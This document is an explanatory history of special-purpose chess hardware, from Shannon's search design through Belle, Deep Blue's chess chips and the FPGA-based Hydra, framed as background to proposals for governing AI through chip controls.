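# Special-purpose hardware for chess and Go, its displacement by commodity processors, and the control of AI through chips

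## What a game-playing program computes, and why people built chips for it

Between the late 1970s and 2017, the strongest chess and Go programs often ran on special-purpose hardware, meaning circuits designed to do one task or a narrow family of tasks faster or with less energy than a general processor. The first of four generations was Belle, from Bell Laboratories, which played chess on custom circuit boards. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with the help of 480 chess chips. Hydra, in the 2000s, used a cluster of chips with rewirable circuits, and DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017, ran on processors that Google had designed for its own data centres. Programs on ordinary processors later surpassed each of these machines. This history matters outside games because several proposals for governing dangerous AI depend on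 controlling the specialized chips that large AI systems use. Such controls will work only for a limited time if ordinary chips and better software always catch up, but they may work for much longer if chess and Go are poor guides to modern AI.

### How a chess program picks a move

The mathematician Claude Shannon set out the basic design in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), before any working chess program existed. He noted that no machine can calculate every line of play to the end of the game. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about $10^{120}$. A computer that checked one line every microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. Shannon therefore proposed looking a few moves ahead and then estimating which side stands better.

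A program on this plan has three parts. The move generator lists the legal moves in a position. The evaluation function scores a position without looking further ahead. The search control decides which positions to examine and carries their scores back to the position on the board. Shannon illustrated the second part with a formula. Write $\Delta$ for White's count of something minus Black's, and it becomes:

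$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \dots$$

K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are structural weaknesses, and M is the number of legal moves. Scores are measured in pawns. The king is worth 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else. Shannon described the 0.5 and the 0.1 as rough personal estimates, and chess programmers spent the following decades adding terms and arguing over weights.

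The search control works by minimax: White picks the move that leads to the highest score, on the assumption that Black will always answer with the move that leads to the lowest. Suppose White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. One move by one player is a ply, so this is a two-ply search with nine final positions. Let their scores be:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Black's best reply gives |
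|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +3 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, 0 | −7 |
| C | −6, +5, +1 | −6 |

White plays A. Plain minimax evaluates all nine positions to choose this move, but four of those evaluations are unnecessary. Suppose the program works through the table row by row, from left to right. After the first row, it knows that A is worth +1. The first reply to B scores −7, so Black can hold White to −7 or worse, and B cannot beat A whatever the other two replies score. The program therefore skips those two replies. It also skips the last two replies to C, because the first scores −6. It chooses the same move after evaluating only five positions.

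This is alpha-beta search, which looks ahead but skips moves already refuted. Alpha is the score White has secured so far (+1 in the example), and beta is the corresponding limit for Black. The amount of work saved depends heavily on the order in which moves are searched. If the search runs through the same table backwards, from the last entry of row C to the first entry of row A, it evaluates all nine positions. A good move generator therefore has to produce likely refutations early, which usually means trying captures first.

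Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives the size of the best case, which Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore had proved in 1975. With $W$ moves in every position and a depth of $D$ plies, minimax evaluates $W^D$ final positions. Alpha-beta with perfect ordering evaluates

$$W^{\lceil D/2 \rceil} + W^{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor} - 1,$$

where the brackets round $D/2$ up and down. Three moves and two plies give 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, as above. For chess Marsland puts $W$ at about 35. Eight plies then cost about 2.25 trillion evaluations with minimax and about three million with perfectly ordered alpha-beta.

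Even when the count falls to roughly its square root, each further ply multiplies the work by about the square root of 35, or nearly six, where minimax would multiply it by 35. *A short history of computer chess*, a popular account, puts the increase in speed needed for one more ply at five-fold. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the designer of Deep Blue's chips, writes in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that four more plies, two moves for each player, multiply the number of positions by up to a thousand. At a factor of a thousand, a program that took three minutes over a move would need about two days to search four plies deeper on the same machine.

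Stopping at a fixed depth also causes a particular kind of blunder. In Shannon's example, the search ends just after White's queen captures Black's, so the formula scores White as a queen ahead even though Black recaptures on the next move. The remedy is quiescence search, in which the program continues past the depth limit but considers only captures (stronger programs add some checks). At each step the side to move may either capture or accept the current score, and the line ends when neither side has a capture worth making. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one that lacked it but searched four plies deeper. Quiescence search multiplied the number of positions by two to four, while four more full plies would have multiplied it by a thousand. Programs with quiescence search usually spend at least half their computing time on it, so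 a chess machine that could not generate captures quickly would have been of little use.

A program with quiescence search can still misjudge a position. Marsland describes one in which Black is about to lose a queen to a bishop and can push four pawns, one after another, into the bishop's path, where the bishop takes each of them. After eight plies the queen is still on the board, and a program with a simple quiescence search scores the line as if Black had given up four pawns to save the queen, when the pawn moves have only delayed its loss past the depth limit. Programmers called this the horizon effect, and searching deeper was one obvious way to detect more of these delayed losses.

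### Why speed looked like the route to strength

Search speed is usually measured in game positions examined per second. This measure is rough because a program can examine more positions per second by doing less work on each. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what a Deep Blue chip did for a single position, far more than a simple count of pieces requires.

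Playing strength has its own scale, the Elo rating. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw as half a point, is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

A player rated 100 points above an opponent scores about 64% on average, and one rated 200 points above scores about 76%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players who have played each other or shared opponents.

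Few people in 1950 would have expected fast search to produce strong chess programs. Shannon distinguished a type A program, which examines every move to a fixed depth, from a type B program, which selects promising moves and follows them further. He thought type A would be both slow and weak. Even at one evaluation per microsecond, it would need more than 16 minutes to search three moves for each side. Type B also seemed closer to human thought, and most early programmers chose it, but its selector sometimes discarded an important move.

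David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University had written the leading program of the early 1970s, called Chess. In 1973 they rewrote it, replacing its selective search with a full-width search, which considers every move. They called this "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm" in a passage that the Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)* reproduces. The new version, Chess 4.0, won that year's North American computer championship with little testing, and its successors kept winning on Control Data's large scientific computers. A timeline in UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) lists Chess 4.5 at 270 to 600 positions per second on a CDC 6400. The program began to beat people when it ran on the much faster Cyber 176. Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine* (1977) traced the end of the chess establishment's contempt for computers to the program's wins over all-human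 fields in the Minnesota Open and in the B division, for club players, of a California tournament.

Hsu names Chess 4.5 as the first demonstration that an engineering approach built on hardware speed might be more fruitful than imitating human thought. The tournament results alone are not enough to support that claim, because Slate and Atkin were improving their software while the computers it ran on got faster. Ken Thompson, one of Belle's two builders, isolated the effect of search depth by having Belle play copies of itself that searched less deeply. Heinz (2000) reports in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* that the experiments published in 1982 and 1983 showed average gains of 246 and 217 rating points per ply. If each extra ply requires a five-fold increase in speed, that is about 100 points for every doubling. A program could apparently improve from club player to master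 by running on a faster machine, without its programmers learning any more chess.

The gain in strength from deeper search was much less certain than it looked. Thompson's matches had 20 games each, and Heinz judged that none of the published self-play experiments had enough games to measure differences in strength with confidence. By his formula for the margin of error, a 15–5 result is compatible with a true scoring rate from about 56% to 94%, or a lead of 40 to 480 rating points. Heinz then played 17,150 games with Fritz 6, a commercial PC program, at depths of 5 to 12 plies. The deeper-searching version kept winning, but by smaller margins as the depths grew. Builders around 1980 were right that faster machines would play better, but they had no good evidence on how long strength would keep rising with speed at the same rate.

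Shannon had already written that an ideal chess computer would replace the arithmetic unit with a "chess organ" that did the simple operations of the game directly. He expected this to make the machine much faster, but he set the idea aside because computers cost too much. By 1977 components were cheap enough for two people to try it. That year, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, Thompson and his colleague Joe Condon extended the brute-force approach with Belle, a custom-built chess computer.

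### Programs that learn their evaluation

In the classical design, people choose what the evaluation function measures, such as doubled pawns, and write a term for each feature. A neural network replaces this formula with a long chain of multiplications and additions, using multipliers called weights, which can number in the millions. It takes the board as a list of numbers and outputs an estimate of who will win. In AlphaGo and its relatives, a network also gives each legal move a probability, and the search spends most of its effort on the likely ones. This is close to Shannon's type B program, but with a learned selector instead of a handwritten one. A program that uses neural networks this way examines far fewer positions per second than a classical one and does far more arithmetic on each, so search speed is almost useless for comparing their strength.

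Training sets the network's weights. The computer runs the network on many positions, compares its outputs with a strong player's moves or the results of the games, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Shannon had called the inability to learn from mistakes the chief weakness of his own scheme, and suggested a higher-level program that would change the evaluation's coefficients according to the results of games. Training applies the same idea on a much larger scale.

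Inference means running the finished network with its weights frozen. Training happens once and may occupy thousands of processors for days or weeks, while inference happens at every position of every game and can fit on one chip. The two can also use different kinds of hardware. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the network on any processor with enough memory, though perhaps more slowly. A program that "runs on a PC" may therefore have been trained on much more powerful hardware.

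### What a manufacturer fixes, and what "commodity" means

Processors differ in how much of their behaviour is settled at the factory.

| Processor | Settled at manufacture | Open to change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, the main processor of a PC | A general set of instructions | The whole program |
| GPU, or graphics processor | Many simple arithmetic units that work at once | The program, though only work that splits into many similar calculations runs fast |
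| ASIC | The function of the chip | Whatever settings the designers left adjustable |
| FPGA | A grid of logic blocks and switchable connections | The circuit itself |
| TPU, Google's neural-network chip | Circuits for multiplying large blocks of numbers | The network and its weights |

An FPGA is slower than an ASIC that does the same job, but a designer can correct a mistake on an FPGA in hours, while correcting an ASIC requires a new production run. The categories are less distinct than the table suggests. Engineers would class a TPU as an ASIC, yet the same TPU can run a Go program or a translation system, because the two differ mostly in their weights. Deep Blue's chip could only be used for chess, but Hsu made the weights of its positional features adjustable from software, and the team changed them between games of the 1997 match. He also included a connection for an external FPGA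 that could recognize features the chip had no circuits for, though nobody used it in the match.

A commodity processor is a mass-produced chip that anyone can buy and that can run many kinds of program, such as a PC's CPU or the consumer GPU in a gaming computer. A machine can meet either condition, generality or open sale, without meeting the other. The Cyber 176 that ran the Northwestern program was general-purpose, but few institutions could afford one.

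Data-centre GPUs today fall between special-purpose hardware, such as TPUs, and hardware that anyone can buy. Manufacturers produce them in large numbers, and they will run almost any program that suits parallel arithmetic. But they are expensive and sit in server racks, and in October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export the most powerful ones to China. Data-centre GPUs, TPUs and similar designs make up the class of AI chips, meaning data-centre processors built or adapted for neural networks.

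## The case for chess in silicon: Belle, Deep Thought and Deep Blue

Belle grew out of a chess program that Thompson had running on an ordinary computer by 1971. Ritchie (2001), a colleague of Thompson's, recalls in *Ken, Unix, and Games* that the first special hardware did little except generate moves, and that later versions added circuits for evaluation and for parts of the search. Thompson did the programming and Condon, a physicist by training, designed the hardware, according to the historian Allison Marsh in *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master*.

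According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the all-software version of Belle searched about 200 positions per second, and the machine the two men described at a 1981 conference searched about 160,000. Each extra ply requires five or six times the speed, so an 800-fold gain should add about four plies. Marsh reports that the early Belle searched four plies deep, and Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995), in *Deep Blue System Overview*, put the 1982 machine at about eight. Condon and Thompson (1988), in *Belle Chess Hardware*, first published in 1982, claimed only speed as an advantage of their circuits.

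The finished Belle stood 71 cm high, weighed about 60 kg and consisted of custom boards attached to a small general-purpose computer. Most of the parts on the boards were standard logic chips, and Condon's wiring specialized them for chess. Besides the move generator, Belle had an evaluator and a transposition table, which stored positions the search had already examined. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, and the table let Belle reuse the earlier result. It could hold about 130,000 positions in one megabyte.

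Belle won the world computer championship in Linz in 1980, after a playoff against the program Chaos, and five North American championships between 1978 and 1986. It was also the first machine to reach a master's rating in play against humans. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives that rating as 2250 on the US Chess Federation's scale. Marsh dates the master title to 1983, while Hsu, Campbell and Hoane date the performance to 1982. US customs officers seized the machine in 1982 on its way to Moscow.

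The best advertisement for custom hardware came at the North American championship in October 1982, when Belle, a $17,000 machine, drew with Cray Blitz, a program running on a $10 million supercomputer, and finished first. The prices come from the Computer History Museum, which says Belle beat Cray Blitz there, but the Chess Programming Wiki's *ACM 1982* records their game as a draw. Four programs finished level on three points out of four, and Belle took first place on a tie-break that rewarded stronger opponents. Belle had beaten Cray Blitz at the two previous championships, according to the wiki's *ACM 1980* and *ACM 1981*. The $17,000 can hardly include the years of work that two researchers put into the design, but even a draw against a computer that cost nearly 600 times as much supports the case for custom hardware.

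Like the Cyber 176, the Cray was far too expensive to count as a commodity processor, so the contest of the early 1980s was between special-purpose hardware and the fastest general-purpose computers. Cray Blitz took the world title in 1983, when Belle fell to a tie for sixth place. Custom hardware regained the lead in 1985 with Hitech, a machine built by Hans Berliner's team at Carnegie Mellon University. Its move generator used 64 chips, one for each square of the board. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Hitech won all four of its games at that year's North American championship, including the one against Cray Blitz.

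### How the circuit finds a move

Alpha-beta search can abandon a position after finding one refutation, so it often does not need a full list of moves. Belle's move generator, a circuit laid out like a chessboard, therefore produced moves one at a time, starting with likely refutations. Deep Thought and Deep Blue used refinements of the same circuit, which Hsu describes in detail.

The circuit has 64 cells, one per square. Each cell holds a code for the piece on its square, a transmitter for attack signals and a receiver to detect them. The wiring between cells follows the way the pieces move. A cell with a knight on it signals directly to the squares the knight can jump to. A cell with a rook signals to its neighbours along the rank and the file, and the signal passes through empty cells until it reaches an occupied one.

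Finding a move takes two steps. The first is the find-victim cycle, in which all the pieces of the side to move transmit attack signals at once. Every square that receives a signal becomes a candidate, and a network of gates picks the one holding the most valuable piece. The order is queen, rook, bishop, knight, pawn and then empty square, so the circuit also produces moves that capture nothing. A fixed order of squares breaks ties. An attack on the enemy king means the opponent's last move was illegal, so the search abandons the position.

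In the find-attacker cycle, only the victim's cell transmits. It sends signals backward along every path a piece could take to capture on its square. A cell responds if its piece matches the kind of signal that arrives, so a bishop responds to a diagonal signal but not to one along a file. This time the network picks the least valuable piece, starting with pawns, because a pawn that takes a queen usually wins material even if the opponent recaptures. The attacker's square and the victim's square together define the move.

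If nothing changed between one request and the next, the circuit would produce the same capture every time. The machine therefore masks squares that it has finished with. Suppose White, to move, has a queen on d1 and a pawn on e4, Black has a rook on d5 and a knight on a4, and both kings are far away:

| Request | Masked squares | Victim | Attacker | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Rook on d5 | Pawn on e4 | Pawn takes rook |
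| 2 | e4 | Rook on d5 | Queen on d1 | Queen takes rook |
| 3 | d5 | Knight on a4 | Queen on d1 | Queen takes knight |
| 4 onwards | d5 and a4 | Empty squares | Any piece that can reach them | Moves without a capture |

After the second request, the rook has no attackers left. The machine then masks the rook's square, makes all of White's pieces available again and looks for the next victim. If capturing the rook with the pawn refutes Black's last move, the search never makes the second request.

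The circuit works out every possible move in order to deliver one, which Hsu remarks a software designer would find unacceptable. An ordinary processor would have to visit the squares one after another, follow each line of attack to its end, keep one move and discard the rest, then repeat nearly all of that work for the next request. In the circuit, the 64 cells work simultaneously, so the first move is ready as soon as the signals have passed through the gates. This design takes up chip area, and Deep Blue's generator needed about 52,400 gates. A hobbyist who recently rebuilt Belle's generator for a small shared chip, in Tiny Tapeout's *491 Chess*, did not have room to handle all 64 squares in a single cycle.

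Other parts of the design also reversed the usual rules of programming. Belle stored its masks in memory, one set for each ply of the search, because in software looking up an old result is faster than working it out again. Hsu found the opposite on a chip, where his circuit rebuilt the mask each time from the last move searched, at about the same speed and in less space. Deep Blue also had a circuit that detected draws by repetition by comparing the current position with each of those from the last 32 plies. A programmer would avoid so many comparisons and look the position up in a table, but in the circuit each comparison took only the time of a gate, not of an instruction. The circuit could also detect when a position was about to repeat, which the usual table cannot do. The designer of a chess chip could therefore use methods that would have been too slow in software.

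### One chip at Carnegie Mellon

Hsu began as a student at Carnegie Mellon in 1985 with a cheaper plan than Hitech's 64 chips. He put a refined version of Belle's generator on a single chip with about 36,000 transistors, and designed it in about six months. One of his aims was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. The resulting line of machines got there within about a decade. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, list them:

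| Machine | Year | Chess processors | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986–87 | 1 | 50,000, later 400,000 to 500,000 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2 to 6 | 700,000 to 2 million |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14 to 24 | 4 to 7 million |
| Deep Blue, first version | 1996 | 216 | 50 to 100 million |
| Deep Blue, second version | 1997 | 480 | 100 to 200 million |

Deep Thought usually ran with two processors and searched about 700,000 positions per second. In 1988 it became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Over 25 consecutive games it performed at more than 2650 on the US rating scale, which earned its team a prize for grandmaster-level play. Kasparov beat it easily in an exhibition match in October 1989, shortly after Hsu and Murray Campbell joined IBM.

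The two men, with their later colleague Joseph Hoane, worked out how much more speed they needed. Kasparov's rating was about 350 points higher than Deep Thought's. They allowed him another 200 because he had studied the machine's games beforehand, which made a gap of 550. They took from Thompson's experiments with Belle a gain of about 200 points per ply, so the gap called for three more plies. Each ply cost six times the speed:

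$$700{,}000 \times 6^3 \approx 150 \text{ million positions per second.}$$

The calculation rests on the assumption that strength would keep rising by 200 points per ply. But in Thompson's results, Belle's gains had begun to shrink beyond eight plies. Hsu and colleagues replied that the slowdown had not appeared when faster machines were built. Deep Thought, and to a lesser degree Hitech, had played well above the level that Belle's curve predicted for their speed. But those machines differed from Belle in more than speed. Hsu and colleagues themselves suggested that more selective searching or different chess knowledge in the evaluation might explain the surplus, and they admitted that the question was hard to answer. If either explanation is right, the new machines were no evidence that speed alone would keep raising strength at the old rate.

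Their next machine, Deep Thought 2, ran up to 24 processors with a somewhat richer evaluation, but its hardware could not recognize bishops of opposite colours. When each side has one bishop and the two travel on squares of different colours, the endgame is much more likely to end in a draw, as any serious player knows. A software program would have needed only a few extra lines to account for this. Because Deep Thought 2's circuits were fixed, the team had to add a correction outside the hardware, which slowed the whole machine and caused numerous errors where the software search handed over to the hardware. They kept the correction anyway because the missing knowledge mattered so much.

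### A chip that held a whole chess program

The Deep Blue chip took more than three years to design. The older chip only generated moves, but the new one also contained an evaluation function and a search control, and could play chess by itself. A machine with 216 chips of the first version played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. The match was tied 2–2 after four games, and Kasparov won the last two to take it 4–2.

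By Hsu's account, Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses during the match and played to exploit them. He compared it to a 1984 match in which David Levy, an International Master about as strong as Cray Blitz, beat that program 4–0 by steering for positions that computers misplayed. People learn between games, and they can learn to exploit gaps in a machine's chess knowledge. In the slides of a later talk, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu listed search speed as apparently necessary and then asked whether it was enough. For the rematch, the team's first priority was to fit as much chess knowledge as possible onto the chip, in a form that software could adjust, and its second was the chip's speed.

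Deep Blue changed the argument for special-purpose hardware. In a software program, each new term in the evaluation function takes time to compute, so a term that improves the program's judgement may still make it play worse by reducing how deeply it searches. Campbell and colleagues point out that Deep Blue's evaluation time was essentially constant, however many features the designers put in. The 1996 chip recognized around 6,400 features and the 1997 chip more than 8,000. The designers added many of the new features to address specific faults found in the Kasparov games or in practice against Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster the team hired as a consultant after he beat a small version of the machine 2–0.

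One feature concerned rooks. A rook is strong on a file with no pawns in its way, so a simple evaluation gives it a bonus there. But a pawn that can capture an enemy pawn may soon leave the file, so a strong player values the rook behind it more highly. Deep Blue treated such a pawn as half transparent and gave the rook about half the bonus. Campbell and colleagues call this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

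Running the full evaluation at every position would have taken too long, so the chip used two stages, as Belle had done. The fast evaluation took one clock cycle to add up the values of the pieces on their squares and a few other large terms, such as a pawn that no enemy king could catch. The slow evaluation scanned the board one file at a time for features such as king safety, pins and pawn structure. It took eleven cycles, one for each of the eight files and three more to finish, and its circuits filled almost half the core of the chip.

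The chip skipped the slow evaluation when the fast score was too far outside the expected range for the slow terms to bring it back. Such positions are common, because a search that tries every move spends most of its time on the consequences of very bad moves. According to Hsu, the balance is off by more than a pawn in 60% to 90% of the positions in a 12-ply search. Only about 15% of positions needed the slow evaluation, so its 11 cycles added an average of fewer than two cycles per position.

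The adjustable weights let the team adapt the machine without new circuits. Before every search, a program on the host computer calculated the weights from the position on the board and loaded them onto the chips. Hsu says that he did not need to play chess well to design the chip, since he only had to know whether a feature mattered. But the 8,000 adjustable features were hard to tune, and the team set most weights by hand. When they tried an automatic method on the weights for the pawns that shelter the king, they found that their hand-set values had been systematically too low. Changing the weights could not add a feature that the circuits lacked, so the designers had to do without it or imitate it with existing features.

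### Four hundred and eighty chips and one search

The team used software for the parts of the search that they wanted to change. Each of the 30 processors in an IBM supercomputer controlled 16 chess chips, and one of the processors acted as master. In a 12-ply search, the master searched the first four plies in software, which produced about a thousand positions. All 30 processors then searched these positions four plies deeper, also in software, which multiplied their number by about another thousand. The chips searched the last four plies and handled the quiescence search.

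Software thus controlled two thirds of the depth but handled less than 1% of the positions. The chips handled the rest, in the last few plies, so the software could be slow and complicated without holding up the machine. The team used this freedom to search forcing lines much more deeply than others. When one move in a position was clearly better than all the alternatives, the program added credit to the line, with separate totals for White and Black, and searched extra plies once there was enough credit. A single forced move seldom changed anything, but a series of them, such as a long attack on the king, could take the software search to about 40 plies. This selectivity typically reduced Deep Blue's full-width depth by two plies, but a three-minute search still covered every line to about 12 plies.

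The speed of a single chip follows from two figures. The Computer History Museum's *Deep Blue custom chess chip, version 2* gives its clock rate as 24 MHz, and Hsu gives about 10 clock cycles per position:

$$\frac{24{,}000{,}000 \text{ cycles per second}}{10 \text{ cycles per position}} = 2.4 \text{ million positions per second.}$$

The chip did this with 1.5 million transistors and about one watt of power. The museum puts that at a quarter of the transistors in a Pentium II, the leading PC processor of the time. By Hsu's figure of up to 40,000 ordinary instructions per position, a general-purpose computer would have had to run almost 100 billion instructions per second to match one chip.

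This figure is an upper limit, and the builders' own estimates vary widely. In his talk, Hsu gave a range of 25 to 100 billion instructions per second, or 10,000 to 40,000 per position. For the earlier version of the chip, Hsu and colleagues had assumed only 2,000 to 3,000 per position. The newer chip did more, but its list of features was only about a quarter longer, so the estimates probably count different things. All of them also cover the instructions a general processor would need to reproduce the chip's work, and a programmer who wanted to win games on a PC would leave much of that work out.

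Deep Blue's 480 chips could each search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, for a combined maximum of about one billion, which Hsu called the "guaranteed not to exceed" speed. He put the sustained speed at 200 million, a fifth of that. Campbell and colleagues later gave lower figures, typically close to 200 million in quiet positions but about 100 million on average in sharp ones. Searches longer than a minute in the 1997 match averaged 126 million, a speed that 50 to 60 chips could have reached by running without pause.

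Most of the loss came from the difficulty of dividing one search among so many chips. Alpha-beta uses earlier results to skip moves, but chips searching different moves at the same time cannot always wait for those results. The pieces of the search also varied greatly in size. When a chip had examined more than 8,000 positions without finishing, which took about three milliseconds, the software stopped it and split up the job. The master processor was the main bottleneck. Hsu thought more work on the software could have made the system two to four times faster, but the team preferred to spend its time on the evaluation.

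### The slowed chip

A hardware fault let the team test, by accident, how much that evaluation helped. In early 1997 they had one new chip running at 70% of its clock speed, and a bug cut its efficiency to between a tenth and a fifth of normal. It therefore searched roughly 140,000 to 350,000 positions per second, 7% to 14% of its proper speed. This was about as fast as the fastest commercial chess program on a PC with a 180 MHz Pentium Pro. While debugging the chip, the team played it against two of the top commercial programs on such a PC, and it won all ten games.

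Hsu concluded with about 95% confidence that the chip, even at this speed, was at least 200 rating points stronger in games between machines. A 200-point lead implies a score of 76%, at which the chance of ten wins in a row is $0.76^{10}$, or about 6%. Thirty more games followed, some with a single chip and some with Deep Blue Jr., a 24-chip version. Over all 40 games the chips scored 38 out of 40, or 95%, which corresponds to a lead of 300 to 500 rating points.

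The chip's evaluation of each position is the most likely explanation for the results of the first ten games, since both sides examined positions at about the same rate. At 140,000 to 350,000 positions per second, a 180 MHz processor has only about 500 to 1,300 clock cycles for each position, far too few for anything like Deep Blue's evaluation. The chip could compute thousands of features without slowing down. However, the test did not isolate the effect of the evaluation, because the chip also followed some checks and escapes from check in its quiescence search, and the team's own search software was probably running on the host computer.

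Hsu warned that the rating had "no bearing on the real playing strength" of the machine. Even a quick look at the games showed that the commercial programs had serious positional weaknesses, which the chips exploited repeatedly. This also undermines the 95% figure, because the calculation treats the games as independent, and ten wins are much weaker evidence if several of them exploited the same mistake. The later 30 games add little evidence about evaluation, since Hsu does not separate the single chip's results from those of the much faster 24-chip machine.

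He gave more weight to games between Deep Blue Jr. and the grandmasters who worked on the project. Their average rating was in the high 2500s, and the machine outscored them by more than three to one. This gave it a rating above 2700 and placed it among the ten best players in the world, with a twentieth of the chips the full machine would have.

### The rematch

The full Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in New York in May 1997. It was the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match at regulation speed. This version of the full machine played only those six games. Kasparov was rated about 2815, so the score corresponds to a performance rating of about 2875, but Hsu declined to take that figure too seriously because the sample was so small.

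The team's 1995 projection was surprisingly close. They had estimated that matching Kasparov would take at least 150 million positions per second, and a machine that averaged 126 million beat him by one point. The first Deep Blue, at 50 to 100 million, had lost by two points, but the increase in speed explains at most part of the improvement. Between the matches the team more than doubled the number of chips, but they considered the machine's searching ability adequate and spent most of their time designing and tuning the new evaluation function. Two six-game matches are too few to show how much each improvement contributed. Campbell and colleagues credited the result to a combination of factors, including search capacity, selective extensions, evaluation, and smaller aids such as a database of 700,000 grandmaster games that guided the opening.

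Deep Blue's designers acknowledged that its 480 chips did the work of far fewer and that the tuning was far from complete. Newer research also suggested that they could have gained a lot from pruning, or dropping unpromising moves before searching them to full depth. They had left it out of the hardware search because early studies had not convinced them. The chip's manufacturing process was also already behind the state of the art. Hsu calculated that a new design on a better process could search about 30 million positions per second, more than ten times as many as the 1997 chip. In 1999 he was setting up a company to sell such a chip for desktop computers.

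## Hydra and the PC programs that overtook it

Hsu forecast in 1999 that his planned chip could let a desktop computer beat the world champion in a formal match "as early as the year 2000". He suggested in the slides of his talk that if one chip was too weak, a small array of them plugged into a PC might be enough.

Hsu left IBM that October. *Dr. Hsu @ Microsoft* (Gasch, 1999) describes a talk he gave about a week later, which he ended by asking for private backing. He now planned to build a card with a single chess processor for an ordinary PC, though he had not yet started work on it, and to use it in a match against Kasparov in 2001 or 2002. He thought he had a better than even chance of winning.

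The plan was over by January 2000, when Mark Crowther published an open letter from Hsu in his online chess newsletter. Hsu had spent "a small personal fortune" on the rights to the Deep Blue chip, but sponsors doubted that Kasparov would play, and Hsu took the last message from Kasparov's agent as a refusal. A week later, *The Week in Chess 271* (Crowther, 2000) printed the agent's reply. The agent said he had told Hsu that Kasparov would consider a match for substantial prize money once the new machine had proved itself against other opponents.

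In the letter, Hsu also gave a commercial reason for stopping. The manufacturer charged too much for the existing chip, so a consumer product would have needed a new design that any chip factory could make. Without a match in prospect, Hsu did not have the energy to start that design. The biographical entry *Hsu, Feng-Hsiung 1959-* lists research work at Compaq and Hewlett-Packard after IBM, but no chess company. Desktop computers later beat a world champion without a chess chip.

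### A chess machine on rewirable chips

An ASIC is cheap to copy but expensive to design, which makes it a poor fit for a product with few buyers. A programmer who posts as matthewlai, in *FPGA chess*, an online forum thread, gave rough figures: about $1 million to set up an ASIC and $1 for each copy, against $100 and $10 for an FPGA. The ASIC becomes cheaper only when

$$1{,}000{,}000 + n < 100 + 10n,$$

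or after about 111,000 copies. A chess machine that exists in one copy, or a few dozen, is far below that number.

The Austrian programmer Christian Donninger, known as Chrilly, began writing a chess program for an FPGA around 2001. ChessBase, the German company that published the PC program Fritz, paid for the work and hoped to sell the result. ChessBase's *What is Brutus?* (2002) describes an early version called Brutus, which ran on one FPGA card in a standard PC and scored 50% in its first tournament. It never became a consumer product. The PAL Group, a company in the United Arab Emirates, took over the project and renamed it Hydra. ChessBase's *Nine-headed monster wins Paderborn* calls the new machine "essentially Brutus".

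Hydra divided the search much as Deep Blue had. *The Chess Monster Hydra* (Donninger and Lorenz, 2004) explains that ordinary PCs searched near the root, the first few moves from the position on the board. FPGA cards searched near the leaves, where the lines end and nearly all the positions lie. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Hydra*, each card handled the last three plies, the quiescence search and every evaluation. The software typically sent each card 100,000 such jobs per second.

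The jobs had to be that large because communication between the PC and the card was slow. As matthewlai points out, a card that only evaluated positions would be useless even if it did so instantly, since sending a position to the card and waiting for the answer takes far longer than evaluating it on the PC's own processor. Searching three plies is enough work to justify the wait, but the software cannot control the search during those plies.

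Donninger's main argument for this design was that adding chess knowledge slows down a PC program but not a chess circuit. The same argument had applied to Deep Blue, but unlike its designers, Donninger could add a circuit without ordering a new chip.

The new circuits still took up space on the FPGA, which builds its logic from small blocks called lookup tables. The design used 18,403 of the chip's 24,576 lookup tables, or 75%, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, so Donninger could add about a third more circuitry before he had to remove something or buy a larger chip.

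PC programmers were also finding that adding chess knowledge weakened their programs less than they had feared. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) reports that ChessBase had begun adding knowledge to Fritz about 18 months earlier, to make it play more like a person. The company expected worse results against other programs and decided to accept them, but Fritz did not become measurably weaker. Although this was ChessBase's own judgement of a product it was selling, it weakens the case for hardware built partly to add knowledge without slowing the search.

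### How fast and how strong Hydra was

Accounts of Hydra's hardware disagree, mainly because the machine kept growing. Brutus had one card in 2002. Macon's *Hydra* (2004) lists eight cards in August 2004, which matches the Chessprogramming wiki's description of four servers with two cards each, later expanded to eight servers. ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) describes a 32-processor machine that June, while IEEE Spectrum described a cluster of 64 computers in Abu Dhabi two months later. The 2005 figures are compatible if the cluster had 64 nodes and Hydra used half of them against Adams.

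The usual figure for its speed is about 150 million positions per second. Joost Buijs, another poster in the forum thread, associates it with 64 cards, which would make each card about as fast as one of Deep Blue's chips:

$$\frac{150 \text{ million}}{64} \approx 2.3 \text{ million positions per second.}$$

At that speed, the whole machine was in the same range as Deep Blue, which had averaged 126 million in its longer searches.

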